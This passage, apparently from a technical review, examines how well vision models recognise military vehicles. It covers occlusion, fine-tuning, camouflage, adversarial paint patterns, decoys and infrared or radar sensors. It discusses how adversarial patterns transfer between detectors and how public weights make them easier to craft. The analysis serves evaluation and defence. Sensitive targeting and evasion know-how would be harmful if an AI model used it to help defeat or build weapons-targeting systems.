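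Published COCO scores give a rough idea of what these models can do on familiar images. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (2023), which introduced RT-DETR, lists the scores for R101. Huang, Kane and colleagues (2026) list those for YOLO11 X in *Revisiting Real-Time Detection Transformer with Efficient Encoder Design*.

| Objects and measure | RT-DETR R101, COCO | RT-DETR R101, STORE | YOLO11 X, COCO | YOLO11 X, STORE |
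|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, AP@0.5 | 72.7 | 29.3 | 71.6 | 24.5 |
| All, AP@0.5:0.95 | 54.3 | 15.9 | 54.6 | 14.8 |
| Small, AP@0.5:0.95 | 36.0 | 7.7 | 37.7 | 7.4 |
| Medium, AP@0.5:0.95 | 58.8 | 25.0 | 59.7 | 24.2 |
| Large, AP@0.5:0.95 | 72.1 | 54.9 | 70.2 | 53.4 |

Both detectors keep about three quarters of their COCO score on large objects in STORE, two fifths on medium ones and one fifth on small ones. Because scores fall within every size group, STORE's greater number of small objects can't fully explain why it is harder. Something besides size also lowers the scores, most of all for objects that cover few pixels.

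The comparison is loose, though. The COCO figures are averages over 80 classes, while the STORE figures are averages over two. The detectors were trained on COCO's training images, which come from the same source as its test images. The size groups are wide, so "small" objects could be 30 pixels across in one dataset and 8 in the other. The published RT-DETR figures are for a version trained without Objects365, but Liezenga and colleagues list that dataset in the training data for theirs.

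Civilian aerial images are also hard for these models. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five detectors that take class names as text, using 3,592 aerial images with 80 categories. The best had an F1 score of 27.6%. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of objects found, and is low if either is low. The main difficulty was choosing the right name, since cutting the list of names from 80 to about 3 per image improved results fifteenfold. On VisDrone, a civilian drone dataset, YOLO-World scored only 8.59 mAP without drone training and 12.2 with it, according to *Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method with Benchmark Construction for UAV-based Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2025).

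Occlusion can reduce accuracy even for subjects that are very common on the web, such as dogs. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to name dog breeds with 90% accuracy. When they added simulated snow, rain, bars, blackouts or motion blur to the test photographs, at strengths from 20% to 80%, accuracy fell to 38%.

The STORE footage shows cars and vans at the same sites as the tanks. Scoring cars and tanks of equal size separately would help show how much of the difficulty comes from the vehicle being unfamiliar and how much from poor image quality, but the single "vehicle" class prevents this comparison.

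### From web photographs to street video

Early results on telling military vehicles from civilian ones looked strong. *Zero-Shot Multimodal Deep Learning Models for Military Vehicle Detection* (Rösch, Deuser and colleagues, 2023), published by NATO's science and technology organisation, tested CLIP on sorting about 5,500 web images into military vehicle, civilian vehicle and no vehicle. CLIP's F1 score for military vehicles was 0.91 with a bare term for each class, 0.94 with whole sentences, and 0.99 when five differently worded sentences per class were averaged. Removing the colour from the images made almost no difference, so CLIP wasn't identifying military vehicles by their green paint alone.

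These vehicles were usually in the middle of the picture and filled much of it. Rösch and colleagues also developed their wording on the same images they scored, so 0.99 is somewhat optimistic. They then tried the wording on frames from ten YouTube videos, filmed with dashboard cameras, phones and surveillance cameras. On the five military videos, F1 ranged from 0.65 to 1.0.

The errors were mostly misses. In three of the five military videos, CLIP detected only 50% to 64% of the frames with a military vehicle, though at least 92% of its detections were correct. High precision was easier to reach because the videos were labelled only "military vehicle" or "no vehicle", so the test didn't require telling army trucks from civilian ones.

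Some of the misses came from CLIP's standard preprocessing, not from what the model had learned. It crops a square from the centre of each image, which often cut out the vehicles in the worst video because they were at the right-hand edge. Shrinking the whole frame instead raised F1 from 0.65 to 0.87. This kind of failure is easy to mistake for distribution shift, but it takes very little work to fix. Tanks in the background remained a problem, as small objects were for the detectors on STORE.

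### Snow and bars

Van Woerden and colleagues tested CLIP-type models with five occlusion patterns. Two were scattered patterns, "snow" made of dots one to three pixels across and "rain" made of thin streaks. The other three hid larger connected areas: a blackout that slides in from the left, six vertical bars, and random cells of a 10 × 10 grid.

They summarise each model's robustness with the normalised area under the curve (NAUC). If A₀ is the accuracy on clean images and A₁ to Aₙ are the accuracies as the covered share rises in equal steps to 100%, then

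NAUC = (1/A₀) × (1/n) × Σᵢ (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁)/2,

where the sum runs over the n steps. This is the average accuracy over all levels of occlusion, divided by the clean accuracy. A model that lost nothing would score 1.

Suppose model P is right on 90% of clean images, 50% of half-covered ones and 6% of fully covered ones. Its average accuracy over the two intervals is (70 + 28) / 2 = 49%, and dividing that by its clean accuracy gives an NAUC of 49 / 90, or 0.54. Model Q scores 50%, 40% and 6%, so its average is 34% and its NAUC is 34 / 50, or 0.68. Q therefore counts as more robust, although P is at least as accurate at every level. Guessing adds to the effect, because with 18 classes a model looking at a plain grey square is still right about 5.6% of the time, which is a larger share of a low clean accuracy than of a high one.

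Scattered occlusion reduced accuracy far more than solid occlusion. PE-Core-L, a recent CLIP-type model with 320 million parameters, was 81.0% accurate on clean images. Its NAUC was about 61% for snow and rain and averaged 79% for the other three occlusion types. With 80% of the image covered, bars lowered its accuracy by 21.6 points and rain by 60.2.

A bar hides some parts of a tank completely but leaves others intact, so a visible turret may be enough to identify it, whereas snow slightly degrades every part. Van Woerden and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced one model's answer. Under the sliding blackout, those regions stayed on the visible part of the vehicle. Under rain, they began to shift into the background at 20% coverage, and at 70% most of them were off the vehicle.

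The design of the network matters too. Older convolutional networks build their description of an image from small neighbourhoods, while vision transformers divide it into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer. Two of OpenAI's original CLIP models, one convolutional and one a transformer, both had a clean accuracy of 34.8%. Under snow, the transformer's NAUC was 60.0% and the convolutional network's was 38.2%. The normalisation can't have caused this gap, because their clean accuracy was equal. Under the sliding blackout, the two scored nearly the same.

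Larger models were also more robust. In the PE-Core family, average NAUC rose from 56.0% at 90 million parameters to 76.6% at 1.88 billion, and clean accuracy rose from 70.5% to 88.5%. Training seems to matter apart from size, because PE-Core-L beat CLIPA-L, a model of about the same size trained with a different method, by 25.4 points on clean images and 6.7 points in NAUC. Van Woerden and colleagues credit better training data and stronger random changes to the training images. But PE-Core-L also used 336 × 336 pixel images, against 224 × 224 for CLIPA-L, which may explain some of the difference.

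### What fine-tuning gains and costs

Van Woerden and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIPA-L on their 16 photographs per class. Without fine-tuning, the model's clean accuracy was 55.6%. Training only a new last layer (a linear probe) raised it to 84.0% according to their results table, or 88.0% according to their abstract. Full fine-tuning raised it to 93.3%. A few hundred military photographs removed most of the errors, at least on test photographs of the same kind.

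Under snow, NAUC fell from 54.0% to 36.0% with the probe and to 44.5% with full fine-tuning, so both appear to reduce robustness by this measure. NAUC is normalised by clean accuracy, so multiplying the two gives the average accuracy over all levels of occlusion.

| CLIPA-L | Clean accuracy | NAUC, snow | Average accuracy, snow | Average accuracy, sliding blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% | 42.3% |
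| Linear probe | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% | 62.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% | 70.3% |

Full fine-tuning has a lower NAUC than zero-shot use but a much higher average accuracy. Its accuracy drops more as the snow thickens because it starts higher, but according to van Woerden and colleagues, it was at least on par with zero-shot use at every level of snow. An operator would therefore have no reason to prefer the zero-shot model, so it is misleading to call this a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

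The linear probe was more accurate than the zero-shot model in clear conditions but less accurate in heavy snow. With snow covering 30% of the image, the probe scored 43.1%, having lost almost half its accuracy, while the zero-shot model scored 49.1%, having lost 6.5 points. Across all levels of snow, the two averaged the same. Under the sliding blackout, the probe was far better on average. The six-point gap at 30% snow amounts to about 30 photographs, and van Woerden and colleagues ran each evaluation once, so its exact size is uncertain.

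They suggest that a model's robustness to occlusion arises mostly in its early and middle layers, which represent small patches of the image. Training a linear probe doesn't change those layers. The probe learns which features separate the classes in clean photographs, including features that a little snow destroys. They recommend training with simulated occlusion, which seems sensible, though they didn't test it.

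Full fine-tuning also did better than a linear probe when the shift was real rather than simulated. In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization*, Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues (2023) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory trained CLIP on satellite images and tested it on images with a geographic shift. Zero-shot CLIP classified 17.8% of the shifted images correctly, the linear probe 40.4% and the fully fine-tuned model 55.6%. Averaging the fine-tuned model's parameters over the last ten rounds of training raised its accuracy to 58.0%. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models lost much of their robustness when fine-tuned, and blending the original parameters with the fine-tuned ones recovered some of it.

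VisDrone fine-tuning reduced the STORE detectors' performance much more than full fine-tuning reduced CLIPA-L's, probably because the VisDrone images were less similar to the test images. Van Woerden and colleagues fine-tuned CLIPA-L on clean photographs of the vehicles it had to identify, then tested it on the same kind of photograph with parts covered. The STORE detectors were fine-tuned on drone images of Chinese traffic, then tested on finding tanks in images taken from the ground in Norway.

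Training on more military photographs doesn't remove the problem of occlusion either. *Integrating shape- and CNN-based features for zero-shot and low-shot learning*, by Basu, Dey and colleagues working with the US Army, used about 26,000 web images of five Army vehicles, a large set for this field. Classifiers fine-tuned on these images still made more mistakes as simulated terrain, distortion or colour changes affected more of the vehicle. Adding a description of the vehicle's outline improved one network's accuracy by 10 to 12% when half the vehicle was affected, but did little for another network. When terrain hid most of an MRAP, a tall armoured truck, the outline-based model sometimes misclassified it as a Humvee, since both are boxy.

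Fine-tuning also depends on labels that match what the user needs to identify. Parrish, Corns and Schreiner (2025), in *Analyzing Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) of Armored Vehicles*, fine-tuned eight civilian models on 1,066 web photographs, with Western designs labelled "friend" and Warsaw Pact designs "foe". Test accuracy ranged from 59% to 91%. They judged these accuracies too low for many combat situations, where they would want at least 95%.

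The test was also too small to rank the models. All eight accuracies are multiples of 1/32, so the test set evidently had 32 images, and the best model got 29 of them right. With so few images, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. Even a perfect score would only show that the model can identify where a tank was designed, and such a model would still classify a Ukrainian T-72 as "foe".

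### Newer models and footage from Ukraine

Large vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text, have broader knowledge than CLIP. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) used YOLO-World to find military vehicles in 2,595 images and asked such a model to name them. The images showed eight classes of vehicle at distances of one to five kilometres. When asked to describe the vehicle before naming it, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 68% of the time at one kilometre, 69% at two and 34% at three to five.

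These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. The models often used a different word from the official label, so Ranasinghe and colleagues counted the most frequent answer for each class as correct. A model that called every armoured carrier a tank could therefore have scored 100% on that class. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better. The drop in accuracy beyond two kilometres will be harder to fix, because a distant vehicle covers too few pixels to show much detail.

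Their work also shows that a model can locate a vehicle it can't name. In their examples, YOLO-World couldn't name a tank or a tractor correctly, but it located them about as well when given only the word "vehicle". Its confidence scores for unfamiliar objects were often in the hundredths or thousandths. AP barely penalises this, but an operator who hides every box below 0.5 would not see a tank scored that low.

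The wording of a question can make a model look better than it is. *SAMChat* (2025) describes a test of how well Qwen2-VL, a large open model, recognised military sites in satellite images. The model did much worse when asked to explain the image than when asked whether the image showed a military area. The second question reveals most of the answer, so it is a fair test only if the user will already suspect a military site.

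Few published tests use footage from an actual war. Alblas and colleagues took three public videos from Ukraine, cropped 289 vehicle images using bounding boxes, and had the model PE-Core-L classify them by function, such as armoured carrier or self-propelled artillery. Without fine-tuning, the model classified 81%, 88% and 45% of the images correctly in the three videos. The 45% came from the video with the poorest picture quality. Classifying vehicles by function was easier than naming 18 vehicle types, the model didn't have to find the vehicles itself, and the videos may have been in its training data.

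The first video had snow on the ground, and the model still scored 81%, so this may be much less of a problem than the falling snow that van Woerden and colleagues simulated. Alblas and colleagues also looked at which images the model represented as similar. Photographs of dogs grouped by breed, but the Ukrainian images did not consistently group by vehicle type. After subtracting the average for each vehicle type, Alblas and colleagues found that the images grouped largely by video. The model's representation of a vehicle seems to include a good deal of information about the road, the light and the camera, which would all differ in another video.

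## Tests of camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

Simulated snow and grey bars hide random parts of a vehicle, whereas a crew chooses which parts to cover. Ordinary camouflage, such as paint, branches and nets, is meant to hide a vehicle from human eyes. It also makes a detector miss the vehicle or, if the vehicle is still plainly visible, misidentify its type. Adversarial camouflage is a pattern designed to mislead a vision model, usually into treating the vehicle as background, so it too typically causes a miss. A decoy is a fake target that causes a false alarm.

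Researchers have tested ordinary camouflage in real photographs, but adversarial patterns mostly in edited images and on toy cars. Evidence on decoys comes mainly from news reports.

### Vehicles under branches and nets

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how much ordinary camouflage reduces the performance of a detector fine-tuned on photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. They used GroundingDINO, a detector that takes class names as text, and chose a version pretrained on Objects365 and three other large general datasets. They fine-tuned it on 360 photographs, 24 for each of 15 vehicle types.

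The test photographs show seven of those types, with 190 images of bare vehicles and 303 of camouflaged ones. Of the camouflaged images, 93 show vehicles covered with foliage, 141 with netting and 69 with multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to work against several kinds of sensor, including infrared. On the stricter metric, AP@0.5:0.95, the detector's score fell from 86.6 on bare vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

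The first row of the table breaks this result down by type of camouflage. The other rows give the results after Stein and colleagues added altered copies of the training photographs, which made up a quarter of the training mix.

| Added training images | Bare vehicles | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
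| Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen edits | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Most of the vehicles are close to the camera and easy to see, so Stein and colleagues think the main difficulty was identifying the type, not finding the vehicle. Six of the seven types share the same general build, with a hull, tracks, a turret and a barrel, and branches cover the details that distinguish them. An army that only wanted to detect armoured vehicles would probably lose much less than 30 points. But the list includes the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, and an army in Ukraine would care about the difference.

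Multi-spectral camouflage lowered performance by only about 11 points, perhaps because it changes a vehicle's surface but leaves its outline mostly intact. The comparison isn't quite fair, since photographs of this camouflage were available for only four vehicle types, and neither of the two howitzers was among them. All the photographs were taken in visible light, so the test doesn't measure how well the camouflage works against a thermal camera.

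### What the black bars isolate

Stein and colleagues used Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, two generative models that edit photographs from text instructions, to add branches, nets or multi-spectral covers to the vehicles in the training photographs. The Qwen edits raised the score to 69.9, recovering 13.1 of the 29.8 lost points, even though this version used no real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. The score on bare vehicles did not fall.

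The Qwen edits hide part of the vehicle behind something that looks like camouflage. Black bars also hide part of the vehicle but look nothing like camouflage, so the 5.8-point gain they produced comes just from training the detector on partly hidden vehicles. The further 7.3 points from the Qwen edits are then the benefit of realism.

For foliage, the bars raised the score by 4.5 points and the Qwen edits raised it by 20.1, so most of the improvement came from realistic branches. For netting, the bars alone gave 8.1 of the 14.4 points. Replacing half of the Qwen edits with barred images left the overall score at 69.9, which suggests that the model already learns from the edits what it would learn from the bars. The bars are an imperfect control because they cross the whole picture at regular intervals and cover 20% to 40% of it, while real branches hide a different amount in different places.

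The 7.3-point figure also depends on the share of training images that were altered. When half were altered, the Qwen edits scored 61.5 overall and the bars 62.8. The Qwen edits beat the bars on foliage and netting at every share Stein and colleagues tried, so the evidence that realism helps there is fairly solid, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. They highlight the 25% mix because it scored best on the test photographs, and choosing it that way probably makes the remedy look slightly better than it is.

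Neither remedy helped with multi-spectral camouflage at the 25% mix. The editing models produced plausible branches and nets but not plausible multi-spectral covers, probably because general image collections contain few pictures of them. The remedy therefore shares the detector's dependence on what civilians photograph. Fine-tuning Qwen on just 14 image pairs raised the multi-spectral score to 76.5. With half of the training images edited, that score rose to 79.8, but the overall score fell to 64.9.

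Edited images can't replace real ones in training. A detector trained only on images edited with Flux scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on uncamouflaged ones, because it had learned editing artifacts that real photographs lack. *Synthetic-to-Real Camouflaged Object Detection* (Luo, Lin and Lin, 2025) describes a similar loss in models trained only on synthetic images to detect camouflaged objects of all kinds.

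Stein and colleagues tested one detector on close-up photographs taken from the ground. From a drone, the same vehicles would cover far fewer pixels, and nets would probably make the detector miss some vehicles as well as mistake their type. The 30-point drop is therefore better read as the effect of camouflage under easy viewing conditions than as an estimate of its effect at the front.

### Patterns designed to mislead a model

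Designers of adversarial camouflage use a detector's outputs to decide what a vehicle should look like. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), produced with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a system that repaints the vehicle in a photograph. It does so in a way that keeps the vehicle's shape, makes it resemble something in the scene, such as grass or a building, and lowers its score from a chosen detector.

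The patterns were made against two detectors, Faster R-CNN and ViTDet, and the repainted images were tested on both and on two YOLO versions. The images came from COCO and from aerial photographs of cars in New Zealand. The table gives AP at 0.5 overlap, averaged over two styles of repainting. Where it shows a range, one number is for patterns made against Faster R-CNN and the other for patterns made against ViTDet.

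| Images | Detector tested | Original vehicle | Pattern made against this detector | Pattern made against another detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 15.8 | 38.5 |
| COCO | ViTDet | 91.4 | 15.9 | 40.0 |
| COCO | YOLOv5 | 88.3 | – | 30.2–34.4 |
| COCO | YOLOv8 | 90.7 | – | 39.0–39.6 |
| Aerial | Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 22.9 | 11.4 |
| Aerial | ViTDet | 97.8 | 12.4 | 33.7 |
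| Aerial | YOLOv5 | 97.4 | – | 32.3–38.6 |
| Aerial | YOLOv8 | 95.4 | – | 19.3–25.2 |

These drops were far larger than the one caused by real branches and nets, and they carried over to every detector that Fang and colleagues tested. The accuracy of large vision-language models at stating whether an aerial image contained a vehicle also fell, from 96.3% to about 11%.

Some of this is probably ordinary concealment. The repainting makes a car resemble its surroundings, which would hinder any detector. On the aerial images, Faster R-CNN did worse with patterns made against ViTDet than with patterns made against itself, which suggests that the patterns don't mainly exploit the peculiarities of one network. Fang and colleagues asked people which of three methods matched the surroundings best, and they preferred the team's own method, but this doesn't show how often a person would overlook the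 car.

The scores also come from digital edits. The system paints each vehicle in a single photograph, from one viewpoint, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not model three-dimensional shape or surface materials. The aerial images have a resolution of 12.5 cm per pixel, but the system works on copies enlarged from 112 to 512 pixels across, so a pattern could contain details under 3 cm wide that the original camera could not have recorded.

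Fang and colleagues ran a small physical test in which they projected patterns onto 3D-printed models and photographed them with a smartphone. Faster R-CNN's confidence clearly dropped. This shows that a pattern can still affect a detector when photographed with a real camera, but a pattern projected onto a model from a fixed position is very different from paint on a moving truck.

In an early US Army technical note, *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, Yu and Chopra photographed altered 1/35 scale models of the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and a mortar carrier, and found that the changes degraded a neural network's performance.

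### Light, angle and distance

*R-PGA* (2026) gives more informative physical results because it compares several patterns under different light. It tested them on a 1:24 model car, using about 1,200 photographs per pattern, taken from all sides and from above. The detector was YOLOv3, an old version of YOLO. The table shows the detector's average precision (AP) for the bare car, the new R-PGA pattern and three earlier patterns.

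| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| R-PGA | 30.3 | 18.5 | 36.4 |
| ACTIVE | 34.7 | 24.3 | 39.6 |
| GCAC | 63.5 | 23.5 | 81.5 |
| DTA | 78.7 | 80.4 | 90.7 |

In normal light, GCAC looks almost as effective as the best pattern. In low light, it loses most of its effect, and DTA has almost none. Tests in only one kind of light can therefore badly overstate how well a pattern would work over a whole day. R-PGA and ACTIVE hold up much better, so a change in light does not necessarily defeat a pattern.

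*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that existing adversarial patterns work well on the front, rear and roof of a car seen from above, but that most lose much of their effect when the camera is level with the car and facing its side. A drone overhead would mostly capture the views where the pattern works well, while a camera on a ground vehicle would often capture the side.

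The evidence is thinnest on how distance affects these patterns. The *R-PGA* photographs were taken from 20 to 50 cm away, which at 1:24 scale corresponds to 5 to 12 metres. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested distances of 5 to 15 metres in a driving simulator. Those ranges suit self-driving cars, the usual subject of this research, but the military test of GPT-4o described earlier began at one kilometre. At that range, the fine parts of a pattern blur together, which should make it less effective. But the vehicle is also harder to detect, and a coarse pattern might survive the blurring. The short-range tests can't show which effect is larger.

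### Why a public model helps an opponent

If an army builds on a public model, its opponents can download the same weights (the numbers that training produced), photograph their own vehicles under different nets and paint, and check which versions the model misses. The weights also let them calculate how any change to an image would affect the model's score, which makes adversarial patterns much easier to find than by trial and error. If the model is secret, opponents get such feedback only from the battlefield, where it is hard to know why a drone failed to attack.

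Keeping the model secret gives only partial protection, because a pattern made against one detector can also work against another. On the COCO images, a pattern made against ViTDet lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 47 points, compared with 70 for a pattern made against Faster R-CNN. A pattern made against Faster R-CNN lowered ViTDet's score by 51 points, compared with 76 for one made against ViTDet. In both cases, about two thirds of the effect remained when the pattern was made against the other detector.

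An army that fine-tunes a public model falls between these cases, since its opponents have the original but not the modified copy. A copy usually has more in common with its original than ViTDet has with Faster R-CNN, so a pattern would probably transfer at least as well. This seems most likely when the army trains only a new last layer, because the earlier layers stay identical to the public ones. Full fine-tuning changes more of the model, and the army can include patterned vehicles in the training images, both of which could weaken transfer. Fang and colleagues tested transfer between different detectors, not from a public model to its fine-tuned copy, so this is an inference.

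Public weights also help the defender, who can test a model against published patterns before using it. An opponent still has to guess which public model the drone uses, produce a pattern that works from many angles, and paint it on enough vehicles to matter. The digital results are strong enough that an army should assume such patterns exist for any popular model, but it is much less certain that they would work on a real tank a kilometre away.

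### Stripes, tyres and cages

The clearest wartime example of camouflage aimed at models is much cruder than these patterns. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes photographs of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls over most of their surface, including the wheels. The paint is named after the "dazzle" paint of the First World War, which made a warship's course and speed harder to judge. Nothing in the reports indicates that anyone designed the truck patterns against a particular model, so the patterns are better described as a deliberate distribution shift than as adversarial camouflage in the technical sense.

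In the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains that striped trucks no longer resemble the images the drone's classifier was trained on. He expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, until the drone's developers retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks. The other side can then change the paint.

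The results of Stein and colleagues suggest that retraining might take less than that. Their best detector was trained on 1,080 edited images made from 360 ordinary photographs. White stripes, unlike multi-spectral covers, are also easy to describe to an editing model. But repainting a truck is easy too, and Newdick points out that developers could put a lot of effort into one pattern only for another to appear.

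How well the paint works is unknown. Newdick notes that the stripes make a truck more conspicuous to people, so they would help only where no human is watching the video. This is a serious limitation because the Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes battlefield drones as still flown by remote operators. A model could also learn to search for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. According to RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, whether the drone also has a thermal camera, and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

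Newdick also describes Russian bombers with old tyres laid across their wings. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane from above when tyres cover its wings. Moore worked with such models, so the statement is better evidence than photographs of striped trucks, but it included no error rate or model name.

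Crews in Ukraine have also changed the shape of their vehicles, though to protect them from drones rather than to defeat computer vision. They add cages, nets and spikes, and "turtle tanks" carry a shell of improvised armour that covers most of the vehicle. Newdick mentions these as physical protection and gives no evidence of how detectors handle them. The tests by Stein and colleagues provide indirect evidence that such changes could hinder detection. Foliage and nets, which break up the outline, lowered detector performance by two to three times as many points as multi-spectral covers, which mostly leave it alone. A shell that hides the turret changes the outline even more. A detector trained on parade photographs may well fail to recognize such a tank, though a person who has seen a few would have little trouble.

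### Decoys

Decoys pose a different problem from camouflage, because a model can work as intended and still be wrong. If a wooden launcher looks the same as a real one in the image, a model that labels both "launcher" is wrong about the wooden one. This is a concept shift, and training on more pictures of real launchers won't help.

Russian forces combine camouflage and decoys. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes dummy weapons deliberately left visible near real ones that are much better hidden. Suppose there are ten real launchers under nets and ten dummies in the open, and a detector flags four of the real launchers and nine of the dummies. It has missed six of the ten real launchers, and nine of its 13 alarms are false. The same detector might have scored very well in a trial with uncovered launchers and no dummies.

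Decoys can also imitate people. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports that trenches contained mannequins that an AI system could mistake for soldiers. A person detector would probably label a clothed mannequin "person". A thermal camera might distinguish it from a real soldier, unless someone heats the mannequin.

Neither report measures how often decoys fool a model. They also describe decoys that someone recognized, whereas a decoy that worked perfectly would be recorded as a destroyed launcher. News reports are therefore a poor basis for estimating the error in either direction.

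In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) argues that armies should now design decoys to deceive the whole automated chain of sensors and classifiers, as well as the enemy commander. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk and founded a company that makes decoys, so he has relevant experience and a commercial interest. He says the effect on automated classifiers is his proposal, not something he observed. He expects a decoy to work best when it is new, because a system trained on confirmed examples can learn to recognize it.

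Maurin's best-documented example involves radar rather than images. Russia launches drones without warheads alongside armed ones, and a special lens makes the two look similar on radar. He cites media reports that about half of the drones in these attacks were decoys, costing less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A false alarm can therefore benefit the attacker even if the defender discovers the mistake a minute later.

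### Combining infrared, polarisation and multispectral images

A camouflage net that matches the colour of grass may still differ from it in temperature or material. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* that no camouflage can remove all these differences at once. To test this, they mounted three kinds of camera on a drone. The infrared camera records heat. The multispectral camera splits red and near-infrared light into 25 narrow bands, in which paint and leaves of the same visible colour can look different. The polarisation camera measures the direction in which light waves vibrate. This direction depends on the surface that reflected the light, which often makes the edges of manufactured objects stand out.

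Wang and colleagues trained a separate YOLOv5 detector for each camera and combined the detectors' results by vote. The system accepts a vehicle if at least two detectors find it in the same place, or if one finds it with a confidence above 0.75.

| Cameras | mAP at 0.5 overlap | Share of vehicles found | Share of detections correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared | 73.1 | 52.2% | 87.3% |
| Multispectral | 75.7 | 58.6% | 92.3% |
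| Polarisation | 77.2 | 61.6% | 91.7% |
| All three, by vote | 82.7 | 70.4% | 89.9% |

The combination of cameras helped mainly by finding more vehicles. Wang and colleagues emphasize that voting suppresses false alarms, but a slightly smaller share of the combination's detections were correct than with the multispectral or polarisation camera alone. The combination scored 5.5 points higher than the best single camera, or 8.9 points higher according to a second table in the paper, which lists a score of 73.8 for polarisation. The paper reports no score for an ordinary colour camera, so the experiment doesn't show how much an army would gain by adding these sensors to its existing drones.

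The voting also depends on close camera alignment. The vehicles covered only 0.01% to 0.03% of the image, so a small shift can leave two boxes with no overlap. Wang and colleagues enlarge small boxes to allow for this. Without that step, the combined score fell to 26.0, far below any single camera's score.

The test also covers decoys. Four of the five classes are metal and plastic versions of a tank and a missile vehicle, and the plastic versions stand in for decoys. A system that could not tell metal from plastic would have scored much lower than 82.7, so the extra sensors seem to provide information about material that shape alone would not. In one example, though, the infrared detector missed the metal tank because bare metal gives off little thermal radiation.

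All the vehicles were scale models. A real tank has a hot engine and exhaust, which should make it easier to tell apart from a cold dummy, but its crew can heat the dummy and insulate the tank. The training and test images come from the same collection, so the scores do not show how the system would handle a new place or a new kind of net.

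## Tests across sensors and regions

An infrared camera helps against camouflage only if the model can identify objects in infrared images. The drone detectors in the camouflage test were trained on images from their own cameras, but most repurposed models were trained on colour photographs. The accuracy of these repurposed models usually falls when the sensor changes, and it can fall just as far when a drone or satellite with the same type of sensor moves to a new place.

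### What each sensor records

A colour camera records reflected light, while a thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, which depends mainly on their temperature and surface material. Paint and markings mostly disappear from a thermal image, while a running engine or hot exhaust stands out. A tank therefore looks different an hour after it parks, and the road under it may be brighter than the tank at dusk and darker before dawn. Thermal cameras can also show heat as either white or black, and switching between the two inverts the image.

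Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwaves and builds an image from the echoes it collects along its flight path. Metal corners return strong echoes, while smooth surfaces often reflect the energy away and look dark. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points that changes with the viewing angle. Echoes from the many small reflectors within each pixel reinforce or cancel each other, which covers the image in grainy noise called speckle.

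Any camera captures less detail of an object as the distance to it grows. Suppose a camera takes pictures 640 pixels wide with a 10-degree field of view. A seven-metre tank seen from the side covers about 26 pixels at one kilometre and about 6 pixels at four kilometres. Turbulent air also bends the light before it reaches the camera. According to *DMAT* (2025), this causes blur, ripples and fluctuating brightness.

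Drone video is compressed to cross a radio link. Compression discards fine detail, which makes up most of a distant vehicle's image. Jamming slows the link or destroys parts of the signal. Most compressed frames store only the changes from other frames, so one lost packet can damage several frames in a row.

### The same scene through two cameras

Jiang, Viswanath and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the sensor in *GO*, a project with the US Army Research Laboratory. They drove a robot with colour and thermal cameras along off-road trails and trained four networks to label every pixel with a class such as tree, gravel or vehicle. The score is the overlap between the predicted and correct areas, averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect.

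| Network | Trained and tested on colour | Trained on colour, tested on thermal | Trained and tested on thermal | Trained on both, tested on thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| SegFormer | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
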